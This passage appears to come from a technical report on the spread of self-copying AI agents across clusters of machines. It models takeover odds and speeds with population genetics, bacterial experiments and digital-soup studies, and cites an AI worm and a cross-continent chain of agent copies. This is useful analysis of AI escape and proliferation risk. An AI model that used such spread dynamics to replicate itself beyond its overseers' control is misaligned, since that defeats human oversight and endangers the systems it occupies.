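This gives a short proof of Maruyama's result for rare migration. The variant's chance of winning its own cluster is

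(1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r^N).

If D clusters exchange copies evenly, a variant that has won one of them takes over the rest with probability

(1 − 1/r^N) / (1 − 1/r^(ND)).

Multiplying the probabilities of the two stages cancels the term 1 − 1/r^N and leaves the formula for a well-mixed population of ND agents. Marrec and colleagues also get exactly the well-mixed formula when migrants swap places. With 100 clusters of 100 agents, the first stage has a probability of 9.1% and the second 99.993%.

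The odds can change when migration is uneven. In a star of clusters, one hub cluster exchanges copies with all the outer ones. Let α be the rate at which a copy in an outer cluster moves to the hub, divided by the rate at which a copy in the hub moves to that outer cluster. Marrec and colleagues find that the star suppresses selection if α is below 1, has no effect if α is 1, and amplifies selection if α is between 1 and the number of outer clusters. If α is higher still, the star amplifies selection only for slight advantages.

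This explains why a star of single agents amplifies selection when new copies evict old ones and suppresses it when copies fill vacancies. In such a star, the update rule determines α. With 99 leaves, every agent sends out the same number of copies under birth–death updating, so α is 99. Under death–birth updating, every host receives the same number of copies, so α is 1/99. With clusters, α need not take either value, and researchers could measure it from the traffic between clusters.

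Applied to 100 clusters of 100 hosts, with new copies as migrants, the formula for the star gives these odds:

| Relative fitness r | Mostly outward flow (α = 1/99) | Balanced flow (α = 1) | Mostly inward flow (α = 99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.001 | 0.012% | 0.10% | 0.19% |
| 1.01 | 0.05% | 0.99% | 1.34% |
| 1.1 | 9.0% | 9.1% | 9.1% |

If a variant has a 0.1% advantage, inward flow nearly doubles its chance of taking over, while outward flow reduces that chance almost to the 0.01% that a neutral variant has. The direction of flow barely matters when the advantage is 10%.

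In this model, unlike in a star of single agents, it also makes no difference whether variants arise while agents are running or while they copy themselves. Agents reproduce equally often in every cluster, so a variant of either kind is as likely to start in one place as in another.

### Why a hub adds little to large clusters

When migration is rare, a variant must take over its own cluster before it can spread, so its chance of taking over the whole population cannot exceed its chance of taking over that first cluster. A variant with r = 1.1 has a 9.0916% chance of taking over a cluster of 100, compared with a 9.0909% chance of taking over a well-mixed population of 10,000. No arrangement of links between such clusters can therefore add more than 0.0007 percentage points to its chance.

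This is because a variant that has won one cluster rarely fails to take over the rest. With 100 evenly linked clusters, it fails about seven times in 100,000. A hub can prevent only some of these failures. The best value of α for this star, about 10, reduces them to between one and two in 100,000.

Smaller clusters leave more room for improvement. The next table shows the same 10,000 hosts divided into clusters of different sizes, with r = 1.1 and every cluster sending out the same number of copies.

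| Hosts per cluster | Clusters | Chance of winning the first cluster | Odds of takeover in a star of clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 100% | 17.4% |
| 5 | 2,000 | 24.0% | 14.7% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 14.8% | 12.6% |
| 20 | 500 | 10.7% | 10.4% |
| 50 | 200 | 9.2% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 100 | 9.1% | 9.1% |

The third column gives the upper limit for any network of clusters. For a very large star with strong inward flow, the odds equal the well-mixed odds multiplied by 1 + 1/r^N, where N is the number of hosts per cluster. With one host per cluster and a slight advantage, this factor is nearly 2, the known doubling for a star. For r = 1.1, it falls to 1.39 with ten hosts per cluster and 1.06 with 30.

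Substantial amplification therefore needs clusters much smaller than 1/s, which is 10 copies for a 10% advantage, 100 for a 1% advantage and 1,000 for a 0.1% advantage. A star of 100-host accounts could still help slight improvements take over, but not large ones.

Suppression has no similar limit. If the hub cluster sends copies out but receives none, a variant can take over only if it starts in the hub and wins there. With 100 clusters and r = 1.1, the chance is 1% of 9.1%, or 0.09%. But when migration is rare, a small return flow undoes most of this effect. At α = 0.01, the chance is back to 9.0%, and it drops to half its normal value only when α falls to about one in 14,000. Residents arriving from the hub almost never retake a variant cluster, so the variant can persist there long enough for one of its copies to reach the hub and take it over.

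### Frequent migration and unequal flows

The ceiling applies only if one variant takes over each cluster before the next migrant arrives. A variant with r = 1.1 needs about 92 generations to take over a cluster of 100. At a migration rate of 0.001, the value assumed for rented cloud accounts, about nine copies leave the cluster in that time. At 0.0001, the highest value assumed for isolated servers, about one copy leaves. The rate would have to be well below 0.0001 for migration to be rare enough for the ceiling to apply.

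Abbara and Bitbol examine the opposite extreme, where migration is frequent, meaning that the rate on every link in use is much higher than the variant's advantage per round. In their model, all clusters grow for a fixed time, then each restarts from a random sample drawn partly from other clusters. They prove that, under frequent migration, no network gives a randomly placed advantageous variant a better chance of taking over than a well-mixed population does. Networks in which every cluster sends out as many copies as it receives match the well-mixed chance, and all others fall below it.

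Their formula for the star shows how much is lost. Take one hub and four outer clusters, with α = 1/4, so each outer cluster receives four copies from the hub for every one it sends there. A variant that starts in an outer cluster is then only a quarter as likely to take over as one that starts in the hub. If the hub has a weight of 1 and each outer cluster a weight of 1/4, the effective number of clusters is

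(1 + 4 × 1/4)² / (1² + 4 × (1/4)²) = 4 / 1.25 = 3.2.

The variant's odds are 3.2/5, or 64%, of the well-mixed value. The effective number is five only if all clusters have the same weight, which requires balanced flows.

A variant that starts in the hub has 1.6 times the well-mixed odds, but four out of five variants start in an outer cluster, where the odds are 0.4 times the well-mixed value. If most copies flow inwards instead, with α = 4, the average is 89% of the well-mixed value. Inward flow therefore amplifies selection when migration is rare and weakly suppresses it when migration is frequent.

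Abbara and Bitbol simulated this reversal in a star with five clusters of about 1,000 individuals each and α = 4. The star amplified slight advantages when the migration rate from the hub to each outer cluster was one in a million, but began to suppress them as the rate rose. Rare migration lets the variant fill an outer cluster, which is then more likely to send a variant to the hub than to receive a resident from it. The variant loses this benefit when migration is frequent, because its copies scatter before they can fill any cluster.

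Abbara and Bitbol also studied a network without a hub, in which five clusters were linked to each other with randomly drawn migration rates. The more these rates differed, the lower a variant's odds were on average.

For a variant with a 10% advantage (r = 1.1), frequent migration would mean that far more than 10% of copies changed clusters in every generation. Accounts that exchanged that many copies would hardly count as separate clusters. At a migration rate of 0.001, the variant would usually be well established in its own account before migrants made much difference, so its chance of taking over would probably stay close to 9.1% unless the links were almost entirely one-way. For a variant with a 0.1% advantage, the same migration rate is as large as the advantage, so uneven flows could reduce its chance of taking over by a much larger proportion.

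### Tests with bacteria

In *Experimental evidence that network topology can accelerate the spread of beneficial mutations* (2023), Chakraborty, Nemzer and Kassen of the University of Ottawa tested stars of clusters in the laboratory, using the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. Each population consisted of four clusters, which formed either a star, with a hub and three leaves, or a well-mixed network in which all four exchanged cells. The clusters started with about ten million cells per millilitre, and one leaf also received about 10,000 cells of a strain resistant to the antibiotic ciprofloxacin. A low dose of the drug gave this strain an advantage of about 20%.

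Every day, the researchers moved a fixed share of cells between clusters and transferred a sample of each cluster to fresh medium. The bacteria went through nearly seven generations a day, and the main experiment lasted five or six days. The p-value in the table is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the network had no effect.

| Migration rate | Where the resistant strain spread faster | p-value |
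|---|---|---|
| 30% | Well-mixed | below 0.0001 |
| 20% | Well-mixed | 0.003 |
| 10% | No clear difference | 0.40 |
| 1% | No clear difference | 0.64 |
| 0.01% | Star, on day 5 | 0.0002 |
| 0.001% | Star, on day 4 | 0.02 |

The star's lead was modest and disappeared by day 5 or 6, depending on the migration rate. Chakraborty and colleagues also chose some of the comparison days because the fitted curves showed the star ahead then, so the low p-values are weaker evidence than they appear.

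A second experiment varied the direction of flow, with six populations for each arrangement. At a migration rate of 0.001%, the resistant strain spread faster in a star with mostly inward flow than in the well-mixed network (p = 0.02 on day 9). Stars with balanced flow (p = 0.67) or mostly outward flow (p = 0.47) showed no clear difference. Marrec and colleagues predict an effect in the same direction. At 1% migration, no star was significantly faster, and the balanced star was clearly slower.

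The researchers suspected that the hub helps because it collects migrants from all the leaves, so the resistant strain is less likely to die out by chance when it reaches a new cluster. To test this, they reduced the clusters to about 100,000 cells per millilitre, which makes chance losses matter more. The inward star's lead grew and lasted about 30 generations. In their computer simulations, a star was most likely to speed up the spread when about one resistant migrant per generation travelled along each link.

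These experiments measured how fast the strain spread, not how often it took over. Chakraborty and colleagues argue that a higher share at a given time makes eventual takeover more likely. But a strain that starts with 10,000 cells and a 20% advantage is almost certain to survive on either network. The clusters were also far larger than 1/s, which is five cells here, so the rare-migration model predicts almost the same odds of takeover for the star and the well-mixed network, and the experiments neither confirm nor contradict this.

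*Accelerated evolution in networked metapopulations of Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (Chakraborty, Kassen and Desai, 2026) reports a longer test in which nobody added a resistant strain. Mutations could arise naturally in any of the four clusters, and they competed for about 100 generations. The experiment tested every combination of two networks, two population sizes and two migration rates, with eight populations for each combination, or 64 in all. In the star networks, three times as many migrants moved towards the hub as away from it. Small clusters started each day with about 100,000 cells per millilitre and large ones with about ten million.

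In small populations, the density that the bacteria could reach rose faster in star networks than in well-mixed ones, by about 1.5 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 2.5, p < 0.01). The evidence was weaker for growth rate, which is closer to copying speed. The difference there was 0.9 standard deviations, with an interval from slightly below zero to 1.9 (p = 0.06). In large populations, the network made no detectable difference to either measure (p = 0.60 for density and 0.95 for growth rate).

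Genetic evidence supports a real effect in the small stars. Separate populations mutated in the same genes more often in small stars than in small well-mixed networks, by three measures. These stars also contained more bacteria with large improvements. The researchers think fewer mutations compete at the same time in a star, which would let the best ones spread sooner. They found fewer mutations in stars, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.11).

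In the 2023 experiment, the star had an advantage only at low migration rates, but in the 2026 experiment, the small stars adapted faster at both rates tested, about 1% and 0.01%. The number of migrating cells may matter more than the percentage, since 1% of a small cluster is far fewer cells than 1% of a large one.

Theory and experiment also differ on the effect of cluster size. For an advantage (s) of 20%, 1/s is 5, and even the small bacterial clusters were thousands of times larger than that. The rare-migration model predicts that in clusters that large, a hub will not noticeably improve such a variant's odds of taking over. Moran models of single individuals on a star predict better odds, but also slower takeovers than in a well-mixed population. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that neither these models nor the standard ones with separate generations accurately describe how fast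 their stars adapted.

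## How fast a variant spreads across hosts

In the bacterial experiments, arranging clusters in a star changed how fast a resistant strain spread, even where theory predicts almost no change in its odds of taking over. The odds of takeover and the speed of spread therefore need separate models. In a well-mixed population of 10,000, a variant with a 10% advantage takes over in about 184 generations because its copies can land on any host. If copies can reach only nearby clusters, the variant has to spread in a wave from one cluster to the next.

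### The equation for a travelling wave

In a model with 100 clusters of 100 hosts each, arranged in a line, u is the variant's share of one cluster. Two processes change u in each generation.

Within a well-mixed cluster, selection raises the faster-copying variant's share, u, by about s × u × (1 − u) per generation, where s is the variant's copying advantage. The share rises fastest when the two types are equally common.

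The second is migration. Suppose that m = 0.2 and that migrants go to the two neighbouring clusters in equal numbers. Each neighbour then replaces 10% of the cluster's copies with a sample of its own, which changes the share by

0.1 × (share on the left + share on the right − 2u).

The bracket is positive if the variant's share of the cluster is below its average share of the neighbouring clusters. For example, if the variant holds 35% of a cluster and its shares of the two neighbouring clusters are 60% and 20%, migration adds 1 percentage point and selection adds 2.3, so its share of the cluster rises to about 38.3%.

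If the share changes gradually along the line, the bracket is close to the second derivative of u with respect to position x, which measures how sharply the profile of shares curves. Adding the two processes gives the Fisher–KPP equation:

∂u/∂t = D ∂²u/∂x² + s u(1 − u)

The left-hand side is how fast the share changes over time. On the right, the first term represents migration and the second represents selection. The diffusion coefficient D measures how quickly migration spreads copies out. On a line, D is half the migration rate times the average squared distance of a move, so here D = 0.2 × 1² / 2 = 0.1. The equation is named after the geneticist Ronald Fisher and the mathematicians Kolmogorov, Petrovsky and Piskunov, who published it in 1937.

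The speed of the wave follows from its leading edge, where the variant is still rare:

1. If u is small, 1 − u is close to 1, so the selection term becomes simply s × u.
2. Suppose the share falls by a constant factor, e^γ, from each cluster to the next, and that this profile moves forward at speed c. Then u = e^(−γ(x − ct)).
3. Putting this into the equation gives cγ = Dγ² + s, or c = Dγ + s/γ.
4. This speed is lowest when γ = √(s/D), where it equals c = 2√(sD).

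A new variant starts in one cluster and is absent from all the others. Brunet and Derrida (1997), in *Shift in the velocity of a front due to a cut-off*, explain that a wave with such a steep starting profile always settles to the minimum speed. Faster waves are possible if the leading edge is very shallow, because distant clusters then already contain some of the variant, which grows there without waiting for migrants.

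With s = 0.1 and D = 0.1, that speed is 0.2 clusters a generation. The wave moves forward one cluster every five generations and crosses all 100 in about 500. The formula in *Invasion fronts on graphs* (Hoffman and Holzer, 2016), which keeps the clusters separate instead of smoothing them into a continuous line, gives nearly the same speed for this line, 0.207 clusters a generation.

### Steady advance and the S-shaped curve

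In a well-mixed population, the variant's share follows an S-shaped curve and rises fastest at the curve's midpoint, by 2.5 percentage points a generation. On the line, a variant that starts at one end first fills its own cluster. After that, only the few clusters at the front contain both types, and the variant's share of the whole population rises by a steady 0.2 percentage points a generation. If the variant starts in the middle of the line, it spreads in both directions and takes about 250 generations to reach the ends.

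A larger advantage also shortens a takeover less when hosts are arranged in a line than when they are well mixed. Doubling s from 0.1 to 0.2 halves the well-mixed takeover time, but it cuts the time to cross the line only from 500 generations to about 350, because the wave's speed is proportional to the square root of s. Doubling the migration rate would speed up the wave by the same factor.

The line is an extreme case because its ends are so far apart. If the same 100 clusters form a 10-by-10 square and each shares its migrants among four neighbours, D falls to 0.05 and the wave slows to 0.14 clusters a generation. The opposite corners are only about 13 cluster widths apart, however, so the wave crosses between them in about 90 generations, roughly as long as the variant takes to fill its first cluster.

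### Too few copies at the front

The formula for c does not contain the number of hosts in a cluster, because the equation allows the variant's share to be arbitrarily small. In the example, the share drops by a factor of 2.7 from one cluster to the next. Five clusters ahead of the front, it is below 1%, which is less than one copy in a cluster of 100. In the equation, this fraction of a copy grows by 10% a generation and helps pull the wave forward, but in a real population such a cluster usually contains no copies of the variant.

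Brunet and Derrida calculated the effect by switching off growth wherever the share is below a cut-off of one copy in N. Without a cut-off, a wave cannot move more slowly than the minimum speed, because its leading edge would have to oscillate and the share would become negative. With a cut-off, the edge ends before that happens. The length of the edge is proportional to ln N, and the wave slows down just enough for half an oscillation to fit into it. The corrected speed is

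c ≈ 2√(sD) × (1 − π² / (2 (ln N)²)),

where N is the number of copies in a stretch of length √(D/s). In the example, this length is exactly one cluster.

| Copies per cluster | Speed (clusters per generation) | Generations to cross 100 clusters |
|---|---|---|
| No cut-off | 0.200 | 500 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.195 | 510 |
| 10,000 | 0.188 | 530 |
| 1,000 | 0.179 | 560 |
| 100 | 0.153 | 650 |

Because the correction depends on the logarithm of N, it shrinks very slowly as clusters grow. Brunet and Derrida tested their formula in simulations with cut-offs from 0.03 down to 10⁻¹⁷ and found excellent agreement. The slowdown was also consistent with the formula when they simulated a finite number of randomly moving particles.

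The size of the effect is less certain in other random models. *Fluctuating "Pulled" Fronts* notes that simulations of two lattice models showed the predicted slowdown proportional to 1/(ln N)², but its size reportedly differed from the prediction by a factor of about two. For clusters of 100, a difference that large in either direction would put the crossing time between about 570 and 940 generations. The formula is also least reliable for small N, so 650 generations is only a rough estimate.

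### Too few migrants for a smooth wave

A migration rate of 0.2 is far above the 0.001 assumed for rented cloud accounts. At m = 0.001, D is 0.0005, and the wave formula gives a crossing time of about 7,100 generations. The true time would be much longer because migrants no longer arrive steadily.

A cluster of 100 variant copies sends one copy to the next cluster every 20 generations, and only 9.1% of those copies start a lineage that survives, so the average wait for a successful invasion is 220 generations. The newly invaded cluster then needs about 46 generations to become half full before it sends out many variants of its own. Each step therefore takes about 266 generations, and spreading along the whole line of clusters takes about 26,000. If a generation lasts a day, that is more than 70 years, compared with 16 months for the smooth wave at m = 0.2.

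Changes in the migration rate also affect the speed of spread more when migration is rare. Cutting the rate tenfold slows a smooth wave by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. When each step depends on a single lucky migrant, the same cut makes the crossing take more than eight times as long.

### Occasional long jumps

All these times assume that copies move only to neighbouring clusters. Suppose migration works as in the first example, with a wave speed of 0.2, but one copy from each full cluster also jumps successfully to a random cluster every 1,000 generations. By generation 100, the wave has filled about 20 clusters, and on average one jump has occurred. The copy that jumped starts a new patch, which expands in both directions and becomes a source of further jumps. A rough calculation that allows for patches merging gives a crossing time of about 250 generations instead of 500.

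Hallatschek and Fisher (2014), in *The acceleration of evolutionary spread by long-range dispersal*, worked out how spread depends on how often long jumps occur. In their main model, the chance that a jump covers more than a distance r falls in proportion to 1/r^μ. If μ is 2, for example, jumps of more than 100 clusters are 100 times rarer than jumps of more than ten. The model assumes that migration is rare enough for each cluster to fill up before the next migrant matters.

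Their main argument works backwards from a cluster that the variant reaches at time T, at a distance ℓ(T) from its starting point:

1. The variant probably got there through one long jump, most likely at about half-time, T/2.
2. The jump could start anywhere in the region that the variant held by then, which has a radius of ℓ(T/2).
3. It could land anywhere within a similar distance of the target, because the new patch would still have time T/2 to grow that far.
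4. By time T, about one such jump should have happened. On a line, this means that

T × ℓ(T/2)² × ε / ℓ(T)^(1+μ) ≈ 1,

where ε sets how often successful long jumps occur.

With μ = 1.5, this equation holds if ℓ grows as T², so doubling the time quadruples the distance. With μ = 0.5, ℓ grows faster than any power of T but slower than exponentially. Its logarithm grows as T^0.415, a pattern called a stretched exponential.

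The thresholds depend on whether the clusters form a line or are spread over a surface:

| How much rarer jumps become at ten times the distance, on a line | On a surface | Growth of the variant's radius in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 times | More than 1,000 times | Proportional to time |
| 10 to 100 times | 100 to 1,000 times | A power of time greater than 1 |
| Less than 10 times | Less than 100 times | Stretched exponential |
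| Equally common | Equally common | Exponential, as in a well-mixed population |

Smooth equations wrongly predict exponential growth for every value of μ, because they allow a tiny fraction of a copy to land in even the most distant cluster straight away and start multiplying. In reality, a long jump either happens or does not, and the spread depends on the rarest jumps that have occurred so far. Hallatschek and Fisher point out that the variant's advantage therefore matters less than in a smooth wave. In the power-law range, long-run growth hardly depends on how fast each patch expands, although a slower variant takes longer to reach that range.

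The long-run patterns can also take too long to appear in practice. On a surface with μ = 1.8, the stretched exponential emerges only after more than a million times the time it takes long jumps to become important. A variant would have covered the Earth long before then. Hallatschek and Fisher could not identify a clear pattern in their one-dimensional simulations for μ between about 0.7 and 1.3.

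Self-copying agents could differ greatly in how far they jump. Devices that search random internet addresses are equally likely to jump to any reachable machine, as in the last row of the table. An agent that first tries machines in its own data centre would make mostly short jumps and a few long ones.

### Distance without a map

Palisade's chain of four machines on three continents suggests that physical distance is a poor measure of how near machines are to each other for AI agents. A machine is near for an agent if it is easy to find and enter, and its connection is fast enough to transfer the agent's weights. Two data centres on different continents that share login details could be nearer in this sense than two homes on the same street.

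Epidemiologists have a similar problem with air travel, which can bring a disease to another continent before it reaches the next town. In 2013, the physicists Dirk Brockmann and Dirk Helbing proposed replacing geographical distance with effective distance. As *Networked Infectiousness* (2025) explains, the effective length of a link is

d = 1 − ln P,

where P describes the traffic along it. For agents, P could be the share of all copies leaving one cluster that go to the other. The effective distance between two clusters is the length of the shortest route between them, adding up the links.

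Suppose cluster A sends half its migrants to B and 1% to C, while B sends half of its own to C. The direct link from A to C has length 1 − ln 0.01 = 5.6. The links from A to B and from B to C each have length 1.7, so the route through B has length 3.4. A variant from A will therefore probably reach C through B, even if A and C are in the same city. Distance can also depend on direction. If C never sends copies to A and no other route leads there, the distance from C to A is infinite.

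An epidemic that looks chaotic on an ordinary map spreads in nearly circular waves on a map of effective distances. *Networked Infectiousness* follows an epidemic from Beirut that covers the whole network by around day 400, when it reaches the most distant places, at an effective distance of about 11.4. *Saving Human Lives* (2014) shows the same pattern for the world's airports, seen from Zurich, and notes that arrival times are easy to calculate once the wave's speed is known. If nobody notices a contagion until it has spread widely, researchers can look for its origin by checking which starting point makes the affected places form a regular wave. Investigators could use the same approach to find the cluster where a variant first appeared, if they knew how copies moved.

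If each of 100 clusters sends its migrants to the other 99 at random, the effective distance between any two clusters is 5.6. All the other clusters are equally far from the starting point, so no wave can cross the population. On the line, where each inner cluster sends half its migrants each way, the two ends are about 167 apart. With m = 0.001, a variant takes about 26,000 generations to cross the line, but it would complete its takeover in something like 1,000 if the same migrants went to random clusters.

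Measuring distance by the shortest route ignores the chance of arriving by other routes, which matters if many routes are about equally good. *Effective Distances for Epidemics Spreading on Complex Networks* (2016) therefore proposes a measure that accounts for all possible random walks between two places. Both measures predict arrival times about equally well in networks that branch like trees, because the shortest route dominates there.

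*Topological data analysis of contagion maps for examining spreading processes on networks* (2014) notes that Brockmann and Helbing's distances hardly depend on the properties of the disease. By analogy, a faster-copying variant would cross the same map faster. But this isn't true of contagions that need several neighbours to act together. If agents accepted a software update only after a certain share of their neighbours had installed it, changing that share could completely change the pattern of spread.

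### Waves on trees and random networks

Hoffman and Holzer applied the Fisher–KPP equation to networks, with a population at each node and migration along every link. They began with an infinite tree, a network without loops, in which every node has the same number of links. When migration is weak, the population spreads as a wave at a steady speed that barely depends on the number of links per node, so the time it takes to reach a node depends almost entirely on how many links separate it from the starting point.

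More migration speeds up the wave only to a point. On a tree with four links per cluster, the wave of a variant with s = 0.1 is fastest, at about 0.09 clusters a generation, when 18% of copies migrate each generation. With more migration the wave slows down, and at about 75% it stops. A copy that moves outwards reaches a cluster with three further branches and only one way back, so very mobile copies scatter over more and more clusters and remain a tiny share of each. Even when the wave stops, the variant's total number of copies still grows exponentially, but mostly in clusters where it is rare.

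A real network is finite, so the copies eventually run out of new branches. Hoffman and Holzer simulated random networks of 60,000 to 500,000 nodes with an average of 3 to 16 links per node. With weak migration, the average arrival time rose linearly with the number of links from the starting node, and the tree formula slightly overestimated the speed. With very strong migration, the variant reached most nodes at about the same time, after roughly (ln N)/s generations, or about 110 generations for 60,000 nodes and s = 0.1.

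Smooth equations again work only if clusters are large enough to send many copies along each link. But the number of steps between clusters also matters when migrants are rare. In a random network of 100 clusters with ten links each, most clusters are two or three steps apart, compared with up to 99 steps on the line. Adding a few random links can therefore save more time than copying much faster.

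### Takeover times in evolutionary algorithms

Computer scientists have measured takeover times in evolutionary algorithms, which solve problems by copying and varying the better solutions in a population. *From Cells to Islands* (2008) defines takeover time as the number of generations the best solution needs to fill the population under selection alone. Designers often want a long takeover time, because the algorithm may never find a better solution if an early one replaces all the others too quickly.

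Cellular algorithms place one solution in each cell of a grid and let it compete only with its neighbours. According to the review of earlier work in *Centric selection* (2011), the number of copies of the best solution grows linearly on a ring and quadratically on a grid that wraps around at the edges. Spread at a constant speed would produce both patterns, because the best solution advances only at its two ends on a ring, while its border on a grid gets longer as it spreads.

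The shape of a grid affects how fast a variant spreads, even if the grid's area stays the same. *Anisotropic selection in cellular genetic algorithms* (2008) compared four grids of 4,096 cells, from 64 by 64 to 8 by 512, with 1,000 runs for each. Selection was weaker on the narrower grids, meaning that takeover took longer, because copies had farther to travel. If the edges wrap around and copies move one cell up, down or sideways per generation, the farthest cell is 64 steps away on the square grid and 260 on the narrowest one.

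The direction of copying also affects how fast a variant spreads. On a 32-by-32 grid, *From Cells to Islands* made copying more likely along one axis than the other. The average takeover time over 1,000 runs rose with this bias, and rose steeply once the bias passed 0.9 out of a maximum of 1. Beyond that point, the population behaves almost like a set of separate lines, with only rare copying between them.

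Island algorithms correspond to clusters with migration. *Centric selection* describes a model by the computer scientist Enrique Alba in which the total growth curve is the sum of one S-shaped curve for each island. If migration is frequent, these curves overlap and the total looks like a single S. If it is rare, a variant may take over one island before it starts spreading on the next, so the total rises in steps. Many small steps in a row can look roughly like a straight line. The AI worm by Guan and colleagues also grew linearly at first, but it was filling empty machines, so the shape of a growth curve is weak evidence about the process behind it.

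### Self-replicating programs on a grid

In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) started with random programs and no built-in rules for copying, which most evolutionary algorithms have. Their standard "soup" contained 131,072 programs of 64 bytes each. In each epoch, the computer joined programs into random pairs, ran each pair as a single program and split the result in two, so a program could overwrite its partner with a copy of itself. Self-replicating programs took over in 40% of runs within 16,000 epochs.

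Most of that time passed before a successful replicator appeared. A single hand-written replicator added to a new soup took over within 128 epochs in 22% of runs. In the other runs, it often failed for reasons similar to the early losses in the Moran process. In half of all pairings, the partner's code runs first and may destroy a lone replicator before it can copy itself.

Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) later separated the appearance of a replicator in *BFF* from its spread, using a test that detects a replicator before it has spread. The first replicator appeared after an average of 2.5 million pairings. When they also cancelled pairings in which pieces of copied code combined beyond a set limit, replicators still appeared but no longer took over the soup. A population without a dominant replicator may therefore still contain one that cannot spread.

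Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also placed 32,400 programs on a 240-by-135 grid and allowed each one to interact only with programs up to two cells away in each direction. Replicators spread across the grid in visible waves. In a well-mixed soup of n programs, a replicator typically took over at least half the population in about log n epochs. On the grid, the takeover time was proportional to the side length, which is √n for a square.

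If a replicator in the well-mixed soup doubled its numbers every epoch, it would hold half of the 32,400 programs after 14 epochs. On the grid, it can advance at most two cells per epoch, so it needs at least 60 epochs to get from the centre to the far ends. With 100 times as many programs, it would need about seven more doublings in the well-mixed soup, but crossing the grid would take ten times as long. Replicators also emerged in one-dimensional soups. A steady wave there would take time proportional to the number of programs, so 100 times as many programs would take 100 times as long.

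In some of the grid experiments, one replicator took over from another, which is closer to a variant replacing a resident. In soups of programs for the Z80, a real microprocessor, the first replicators to sweep across the grid copied themselves a piece at a time. Later, replicators that copied a whole block of memory with a single instruction usually replaced them.

In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) studied the same replacement in a population with both clusters and long jumps. They divided 524,288 Z80 programs among 32 grids of 128 by 128 cells. A program interacted with an immediate neighbour 95% of the time and with a random program from the whole population 5% of the time. Each grid had its own mathematical task, and programs that solved it interacted more often. The block-copying replicators took over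 even without tasks, because random changes to their code did less damage. With tasks, the replacement was much faster. The block-copying replicators needed only a few bytes to copy themselves, which left room for code that solved the task.

When 5% of interactions are with random partners, the grids are hardly isolated. A full grid makes roughly 250 long-range pairings per epoch even if none of its programs can solve the task, so a successful replicator would reach the other grids almost at once. Cicala and colleagues compared long-range rates by how many tasks the programs solved, not by how fast code spread. Without long-range pairings, the programs solved only the simplest tasks. They solved the most at 5%, and fewer of the harder ones at 50%. In this system, some long-range copying carried useful code to new grids, but too much held back further improvement.

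A replicator's history can also affect its later success. *Tapes Together Strong* (2026) seeded random soups with 1% replicators from earlier runs and varied whether interactions were local or well mixed. Replicators classed as CPU-bound took over almost every time, while those classed as tape-bound took over much less often if they had evolved in a well-mixed soup. These are differences in the odds of takeover, so a layout that lets programs spread quickly may not produce the programs best at invading new populations.

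## Takeover time on networks and competition among several variants

Compared with a well-mixed population, a star of 10,000 hosts nearly doubles the chance that a variant with r = 1.1 takes over, but the takeover takes about 5,000 times as long. *Population structure determines the tradeoff between fixation probability and fixation time* (Tkadlec, Pavlogiannis and colleagues, 2019) explains that the number of steps grows in proportion to N log N in a well-mixed population and N² log N on a star. *Colonization times in Moran process on graphs* (Kopfová and Tkadlec, 2025) gives roughly N² for a ring. The last two columns of the table are estimates from each network's copying rates.

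| Network of 10,000 hosts, r = 1.1 | Steps grow as | Odds of takeover | Generations | If a generation lasts an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well mixed | N log N | 9.1% | 184 | 8 days |
| Ring | N² | 9.1% | 100,000 | 11 years |
| Star | N² log N | 17.4% | 920,000 | 105 years |

On a ring, each end of the variant's stretch of hosts advances an average of 0.05 hosts a generation, and the last resident usually disappears near the point opposite the variant's starting host (Brewster, Lippner and colleagues, 2026, *Fixation location in structured populations*).

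### Why a hub is a bottleneck

On a star, only the hub can place a copy on a leaf, and it makes about one copy per generation. So one leaf gets a new occupant in the time a well-mixed population takes to replace all 10,000 of its members. This alone would make the takeover 10,000 times slower, but a star also doubles the variant's advantage, so the takeover is 5,000 times slower.

The slow turnover that protects a new variant on a leaf protects the last residents on the leaves just as well.

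Takeover is slower still on two stars joined by a link between their hubs. Kopfová and Tkadlec give roughly N³ steps for this double star, which is close to the slowest possible time for a network with only two-way links. Suppose each star has 5,000 hosts and the variant has filled one star. That star's hub sends a copy to the other hub about once in 4,500 generations, and a resident leaf nearly always overwrites the copy before it can reproduce. The variant would need about 120 million generations to establish itself in the second star. If some links run only one way, the time can grow exponentially with the number of hosts.

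*Counterintuitive properties of the fixation time in network-structured populations* shows that adding a link to a network can lengthen the takeover time.

In a large well-mixed population with r = 1.1, failed variants die out after an average of 2.4 generations, according to a formula from Tkadlec and colleagues. For successful variants, their fuller formula, which accounts for lucky starts, gives a takeover time of 155 generations instead of 184.

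Kopfová and Tkadlec also studied the case where residents never reproduce, which amounts to filling empty hosts. An empty star of 10,000 hosts would take about 98,000 generations to fill, because the hub sends many of its copies to leaves that already have one. A hub that skipped occupied hosts, as Guan and colleagues' worm did, would need about 10,000 generations. A well-mixed network of the same size would fill in about 18.

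Takeover can be faster on a suppressor than in a well-mixed population if variants have an advantage only while they are rare, for example because they use hardware that the residents leave idle. The two types then tend towards a stable mixture, and one can take over only if the other dies out by chance. *Competition for resources can reshape the evolutionary properties of spatial structure* explains that suppressors weaken the tendency to return to this mixture, so one type disappears sooner.

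### Faster amplifiers

Tkadlec and colleagues prove that the average time for a variant to either take over or die out grows at least as fast on any amplifier as in a well-mixed population, where it grows as N log N. A variant with k copies can gain another only when one of the k reproduces, which takes about N/k steps. Adding up these waits from one copy to N gives N log N. The theorem concerns large populations, and whether some small amplifier is slightly faster than a well-mixed population of the same size is still an open question.

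Amplifiers can come close to this limit if they have many hubs. In one design by Tkadlec and colleagues, every leaf is linked to every hub, and the hubs are numerous but fewer than the leaves. With 100 hubs and 9,900 leaves, a variant with r = 1.1 has a 17.0% chance of takeover, almost the same as on a star. The hubs together make 100 copies per generation, so the takeover lasts about 9,100 generations instead of 920,000. With 1,000 hubs and 9,000 leaves, the chance is 14.4% and the takeover lasts about 840 generations.

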